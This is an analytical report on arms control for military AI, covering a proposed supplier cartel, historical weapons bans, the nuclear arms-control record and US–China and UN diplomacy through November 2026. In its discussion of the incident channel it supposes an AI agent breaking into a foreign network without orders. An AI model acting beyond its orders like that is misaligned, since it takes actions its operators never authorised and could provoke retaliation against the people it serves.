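Governments have already seen what a two-tier system for AI might look like. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule that gave 18 close allies nearly free access to advanced American chips, barred China and Russia, and set limits for most other countries. The middle group included India, Brazil, Switzerland and Poland, a NATO member that borders Ukraine. The European Commission objected that the rule divided EU member states, and Poland's government protested. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before most of it took effect, and said it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

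The fairness objection is that the leaders would keep the benefits of AI while deciding what everyone else may do with it. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governance must also ensure access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. India had made a similar complaint about IAEA inspections, which it regarded as a way for countries with nuclear technology to hold back those without it.

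The nuclear record gives such countries good reason for distrust. Almost sixty years after the five nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament, all of them still have nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) argues that nearly 200 states will stay motivated to preserve the nuclear order only if the few nuclear-armed states show that they are willing to respect a global desire for equity and eliminate their weapons.

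Vaynman and Volpe could reply that their cartel would discriminate less than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Its members would have to mark their own weapons, and other states could build AI weapons too if they met the standards. Smaller states might also gain, because a country that can recognise its neighbour's weapons has less reason to assume the worst. But outsiders would face stricter conditions than members, under rules they did not write.

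Many governments also want limits on autonomous weapons, and a system that approved these weapons as long as they carried a mark would disappoint them. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding treaty at a meeting in Costa Rica in February 2023, and West African states did the same in Freetown in April 2024. India, however, had argued that a binding treaty was premature, and it voted against a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. The cartel therefore could not win over all the excluded states with a single concession.

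### What if outsiders refuse?

Excluded states could also ignore the rules. Turkey, Israel and Iran already export military drones, and open-weight models lag the frontier by only months. Even a state that signed might not comply. Romania joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, said privately in 1975 that if his country became able to build nuclear weapons and decided to, it would do so with or without the treaty.

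The cartel would not need every country to obey, since a few poorly armed holdouts would not threaten the leading powers. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a holdout matters because of how other states respond. If Iran built attack drones that looked civilian, its neighbours might want the same, and each new holdout would make the rules harder to enforce.

Dual use could make some of this enforcement easier. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that states caught working on nuclear weapons are more likely to back down if they can claim the work was peaceful all along, because they avoid embarrassment at home. A government caught with disguised military drones could likewise remove the weapons and insist that the drones had always been for surveying crops. But Vaynman and Volpe's standards are meant to make military systems unmistakable, so the better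 they worked, the harder it would be for a state to back down without admitting guilt. The cartel could ease this problem by letting states register unmarked systems late without penalty, although some states would then wait until inspectors found the systems.

### What the cartel would have to offer

Countries that give up nuclear weapons can receive help with civilian nuclear power, better access to trade and aid, and in some cases protection by a nuclear ally, according to the Quincy Institute. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2017) suggests "buying out" an ally's sensitive nuclear programme with political, economic and military assistance when threats and export bans are unlikely to work. For AI, the obvious equivalent would be computing power and help using it for medicine, farming or public services.

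But this kind of help is riskier with AI than with nuclear power. A country with a reactor still needs enrichment or reprocessing to make a bomb, so suppliers can sell the reactor and withhold the enrichment and reprocessing technology. A country that receives chips for its hospitals could use them to run military planning software. Suppliers could reduce the risk by keeping the chips and selling access to them over the internet. Russia does something similar with nuclear power under its "build-own-operate" contracts, in which it controls a foreign plant from construction to closure. A supplier of computing power could cut off a customer that broke the rules, but it could also cut one off over an unrelated dispute. Governments that want their own AI capacity would therefore probably ask for chips on their soil, subject to inspection, or for a guarantee that no single supplier could cut them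 off.

The United States and China could also promise never to use disguised AI weapons against a state that followed the rules. They would give up little by promising this if they meant to follow the rules themselves, but outsiders would discover a breach only after an attack.

Excluded states would also need some say over the rules. If every country had a vote, the cartel would lose the small membership that is supposed to make it work. Members could instead let outsiders help write the technical standards and choose some of the members' systems for inspection, without seeing the detailed results. That would give outsiders reason to believe the rules bound the leaders too, but Washington and Beijing would have to accept inspections at places they had not chosen.

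The founders could put these terms to Turkey, India and Brazil before settling them, since all three have arms industries and none would be an obvious founding member. If such countries accepted, the holdouts might be few enough to coerce. If they refused, the cartel would face opponents with their own factories and customers, and Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that enforcement could then be a greater burden than the leading powers would accept.

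## What past arms control and recent diplomacy show

States have often shown restraint over weapons, even with their enemies, so arms races do not always run unchecked. But they mostly gave up weapons they could do without. Since 2023, governments have issued several statements of principle on military AI but have set no limits that anyone could verify.

### Forty-four attempts at restraint

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) list 44 attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They count an attempt as a success if it restrained what states did, whether or not anyone signed a treaty. Their verdicts fall into five groups.

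| Outcome | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, or generally so | 25 | Blinding lasers, biological weapons |
| Worked for a time, then lapsed or collapsed | 6 | Size of navies, intermediate-range missiles |
| Mixed or partial | 4 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, bombing of undefended cities |
| Unknown | 3 | Fire-tipped weapons in ancient India |

About 60 per cent of the attempts with a known outcome succeeded, but this rate is a poor guide to the chance of limiting a new weapon. Scharre and Lamberth give no rule for choosing their cases, and their list leaves out weapons that nobody tried to restrain. They acknowledge that states usually compete without limits. Suppose rivals had 200 opportunities to limit a weapon and tried only 44 times. The 25 successes would be 57 per cent of all 44 attempts but only 12.5 per cent of the opportunities.

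Unwritten understandings add to the bias because failed ones would probably have left no record. The list has three, against saw-backed bayonets, anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, and all succeeded.

The cases also overlap. The Outer Space Treaty appears twice, and several entries concern poison or gas. Five of the successes kept weapons out of places such as Antarctica and the Moon, where they had little military value anyway.

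Scharre and Lamberth explain the outcomes by whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. How much they want one depends mainly on the weapon's military value, weighed against the suffering or instability it causes. A limit is more likely to work if it draws a clear line, if armed forces can obey it in practice, if states can see whether others are obeying, and if only a few states need to agree. Whether a limit is legally binding hardly matters, because states have broken treaties and kept informal promises.

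Military AI does badly on the most important of these factors because armed forces regard it as a "game-changing" technology. Scharre and Lamberth warn that this belief could prevent restraint even if it is exaggerated. The number of states an agreement would need depends on the use. Two governments could do much to control the most powerful models, but a limit on small drones would need dozens.

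Their list includes three attempts to restrict how armed forces use a weapon without banning it. The rules on submarines and the 1980 rules on land mines failed, and the rules on incendiary weapons had mixed success. The submarine rules required crews to bring a merchant ship's passengers and sailors to safety before sinking it, which a submarine could rarely do without exposing itself to attack. Three cases prove little, but a rule that people must take part in major military decisions is of the same type, and commanders may find it just as hard to follow in a fast-moving battle.

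### Poison gas, the crossbow and land mines

Poison gas shows that arms control can fail in one war and succeed with the same weapon in the next. The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned gas-filled projectiles, but both sides used gas in the First World War. By the spring of 1915 they were desperate to break the stalemate, and Germany feared that France would use gas first. False newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have added to that fear. Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead.

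In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas and barely used chemical weapons in battle. Japan used small amounts against China, which had none to use in return. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 helped by setting a simple rule, but Scharre and Lamberth think experience mattered most. Governments now knew that gas would not decide the war and that the enemy would retaliate with gas.

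Military AI today is more like poison gas in 1914 than in 1939, because nobody knows how much it would matter in a war between major powers. A government may rush to adopt it for fear that a rival already has something better. Restraint could become easier once armed forces learn how useful particular applications are, but they learned this about gas by fighting the First World War.

The medieval ban on crossbows failed outright. Popes forbade their use against Christians in 1097 and 1139. A crossbow let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight, which is probably why the nobility hated it. But each ruler wanted crossbowmen in his own army, and by the end of the twelfth century the weapon was widely used.

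Japan did give up firearms, a weapon as useful as the crossbow. From 1607 its Tokugawa rulers moved gunsmiths to one city, authorised almost no orders except their own, and paid the gunsmiths whether they made guns or not. Firearms remained marginal for about 250 years, until after American warships arrived in 1853. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this long restraint largely to the absence of serious enemies at home or abroad. The United States and China are like the medieval rulers, because each thinks it may have to fight the other.

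The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel land mines has a mixed record. By 2022, 164 states had joined, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines since 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Russia used at least seven types of mine in Ukraine, according to a Human Rights Watch report that Scharre and Lamberth cite. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus, decided to leave the treaty. A ban without the great powers can therefore remove many weapons, but members may abandon it when a great power outside it threatens them.

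### What nuclear history still supports

In his 2019 article "How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?", the legal scholar Matthijs Maas uses nuclear history to argue that an AI arms race is not inevitable. He argues that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once states build them into institutions. According to Scharre and Lamberth, many people around 1970 expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades, but only nine have them today. Maas also credits organised communities of experts, who developed the ideas behind agreements such as the ABM Treaty and persuaded officials to adopt them.

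Maas's other lesson is that many military AI systems will probably be prone to what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents". Perrow argued that complex systems whose parts interact quickly will sometimes fail in ways that nobody foresaw. Maas therefore considers promises of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate, because the person in charge may not understand what is going wrong in time to stop it.

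The record of nuclear arms control has become less encouraging since Maas wrote. New START, the last treaty limiting the nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Shortly before it expired, Trump said, "We'll just do a better agreement" (Averre, 2026, *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*). He wants the next agreement to include China.

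That has made agreement harder. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 each. China insists that the United States and Russia make large cuts before it accepts limits. The three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first summit of its kind. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but announced no limits.

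Maas argued that states can slow an arms race, not that they can end one permanently, so the expiry of New START does not refute him. Washington and Moscow together had more than 60,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s and have a small fraction of that number now. His point about the spread of nuclear weapons also still holds, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force. The expiry casts more doubt on the idea that two rivals will keep verifying limits on each other's forces once they have learned how.

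Inequality can also prevent agreement, because either the weaker or the stronger side may refuse. China is behind on nuclear weapons and refuses to accept limits until the leaders cut their arsenals. The United States refuses to slow down on AI because it believes it is ahead.

### Is there an arms race in AI?

Some scholars doubt that there is an AI arms race to restrain. Paul Scharre argued in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2021 that the label was misleading. In an arms race, rivals usually increase their military spending or forces unusually fast, but he estimated that AI accounted for only about 1 per cent of American defence spending. He still worried that competition would lead armed forces to use unsafe systems.

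More recent budgets have not made his estimate obsolete. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 1.4 per cent of its total request, although this category is not the same as AI. Chinese spending is harder to establish. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy estimated from published military contracts that China's armed forces spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, less than 1 per cent of the official defence budget. Including secret contracts would raise that figure.

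However, a small share of the budget is weak evidence against a race. Spending could double in a year, from 1 to 2 per cent, and still look minor. Private companies also fund most development of general models, so an army can obtain a very capable one for far less than it cost to build.

Battlefield evidence points the other way. Späth, whose study was produced in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry, cites reports that Israel's AI systems could generate about 100 targets a day in Gaza, compared with about 50 per year previously. In an American test, 20 people using the Maven targeting system matched a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. More than 200 Ukrainian companies help make AI-powered drones. Späth thinks the United States and China are racing at the frontier. By his study's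 subtitle, "The Race That Isn't One", he means that most countries have no need to compete there.

Official plans also suggest a race. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon called for an "AI-first" force and told officials to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. It judged moving too slowly to be more dangerous than imperfectly aligned AI. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*, *Epoch Times*). China's armed forces have their own programme of "intelligentised" warfare. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, says they want AI to speed up decisions so that they can act before an adversary does.

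The two countries are racing to adopt military AI, even if their budgets do not yet resemble those of a classic arms race. Since both mainly want speed, a rule that slows their decisions would hurt them more than one that limits how many of a particular machine they can have.

### From principles to a dialogue, 2023 to 2026

The United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. It asks states to follow the laws of war, test their systems and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states eventually endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. The first version also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the November 2023 version dropped that call.

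A separate series of summits on military AI began in The Hague the same month. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported the first summit's call for responsible use. China did not endorse the outcome of the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

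In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. Neither side gave up much by agreeing to this narrow principle. The statement did not provide for inspections, define control, or include any promise about the AI systems that would supply a president with warnings and advice.

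Votes at the United Nations show wide support for rules but growing resistance from the countries that matter most. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. In November 2025 the United States and Israel joined those three in voting against a similar resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, which passed it by 156 votes to 5. The Assembly has also voted for talks on military AI more generally, but its resolutions do not bind states.

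Washington and Beijing announced a new dialogue on AI after Xi's visit in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are almost identical. Both say the dialogue will "exchange views on risks and benefits", and both governments promise a communication channel for incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while China's State Council calls it AI. The American text says the next exchange will take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese text says "in November 2026".

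Neither text mentions weapons or defines an incident. A channel could still be useful if, for example, an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network without orders and Washington wanted to tell Beijing so before it retaliated. But each side would choose what to report, and the other would have to decide whether to believe it.

### Shenzhen and Geneva, November 2026

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports a speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had been established and the incident channel was still being set up. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports him saying that the two sides would advance the dialogue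 in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, but neither VOA nor a Reuters report in the *Straits Times* describes a separate session.

The main result was the understanding that people must remain involved in military decisions, but VOA reports that this understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. China's account is also less specific than Bessent's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which said Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The quoted words do not mention military decisions.

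Bessent described the understanding in three ways that would have very different effects. In one sentence he said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He later said that no "major military operation" should begin without a person.

The 2026 campaign against Iran shows why the rule's wording matters. If the rule covers only the start of a major operation, one order from the president would have satisfied it for all 38 days, however the armed forces chose their 13,000 targets. If it covers every decision to strike, people would have had to consider each target. On the first day, when planners selected more than 1,000 targets, one person reviewing them one by one would have had less than 90 seconds for each. Such a review might meet the rule without giving anyone real control, which is the problem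 Maas warned about.

Small drones are also hard to keep under human control. Ukraine says a person confirms every strike, but Späth points out that nobody can stop a drone after jamming has cut its connection. He expects armies to give up human confirmation because it slows them down. A rule that covers only "major" operations would not prevent this.

Liao, who supports the understanding, told VOA that governments still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Working through such scenarios with Chinese officials would show which decisions each side thinks a person must make. The United States could also write its promise into law. According to Frudd, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human responsibility and judgement in the armed forces, but Congress has not passed them. A law would make a reversal more public, but it would not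 let China inspect anything.

The understanding did not slow the wider competition. The *Straits Times* reports that the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met. The leaders still discussed a military limit, which is encouraging for selective arms control, though a written limit would have been more encouraging.

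Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended two days after the Shenzhen meeting. They took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Seven countries, led publicly by Brazil, had proposed negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted such rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

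Countries at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to begin in 2026.

Requiring consensus does not always prevent a useful limit, since the same convention banned blinding lasers in 1995. That ban was narrow and required armed forces to give up little. Broad rules on autonomous weapons would require them to give up capabilities they value much more, especially after what they have seen in Ukraine.

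Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate outside the convention, as opponents of land mines did in the 1990s. After the convention's members agreed only to modest rules on mines, Canada invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere, and 122 signed a full ban in 1997. Around 100 states could do the same for autonomous weapons. Such a treaty might stigmatise the weapons, but it would probably begin without the United States, Russia and Israel. It could also lose members if they came to feel threatened, as the land-mine treaty has.

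### How far each step goes

A verifiable limit must state what a government may not do and give others a way to detect violations. None of the steps so far does both.

| Step | Who supports it | Grade | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US political declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 states, without China or Russia | Shared principle | Any means of checking |
| Military AI summits, 2023–2026 | About 60 states at first, 35 at the latest | Shared principle | China since 2024 and the United States since 2026 |
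| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | United States and China | Shared principle | A definition of human control |
| UN resolutions, 2024–2025 | Large majorities | Talk | Binding force, and support from leading military powers |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Talk | Any limit on either side |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | United States and China, by Bessent's account | Shared principle | A published text |
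| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Members of the convention, by consensus | Talk | Agreement that rules should bind |

The trend is mixed. The latest understanding between the United States and China covers more than nuclear weapons, unlike the one Biden and Xi reached, but it is less well documented. The United States has moved from sponsoring principles for military AI to voting against work on binding rules for autonomous weapons.

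These steps also do not separate military from civilian AI in the way Vaynman and Volpe propose. Several apply only to military use, but none requires military systems to carry a mark, run on special hardware or stay on a separate network. The incident channel covers all AI, and the exchange on testing that Bessent expects would cover advanced models in general.

Civilian AI law separates civilian from military systems by leaving the military ones out. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence. Both exclusions depend on how someone uses a system, and neither the law nor the treaty makes that use visible to outsiders.
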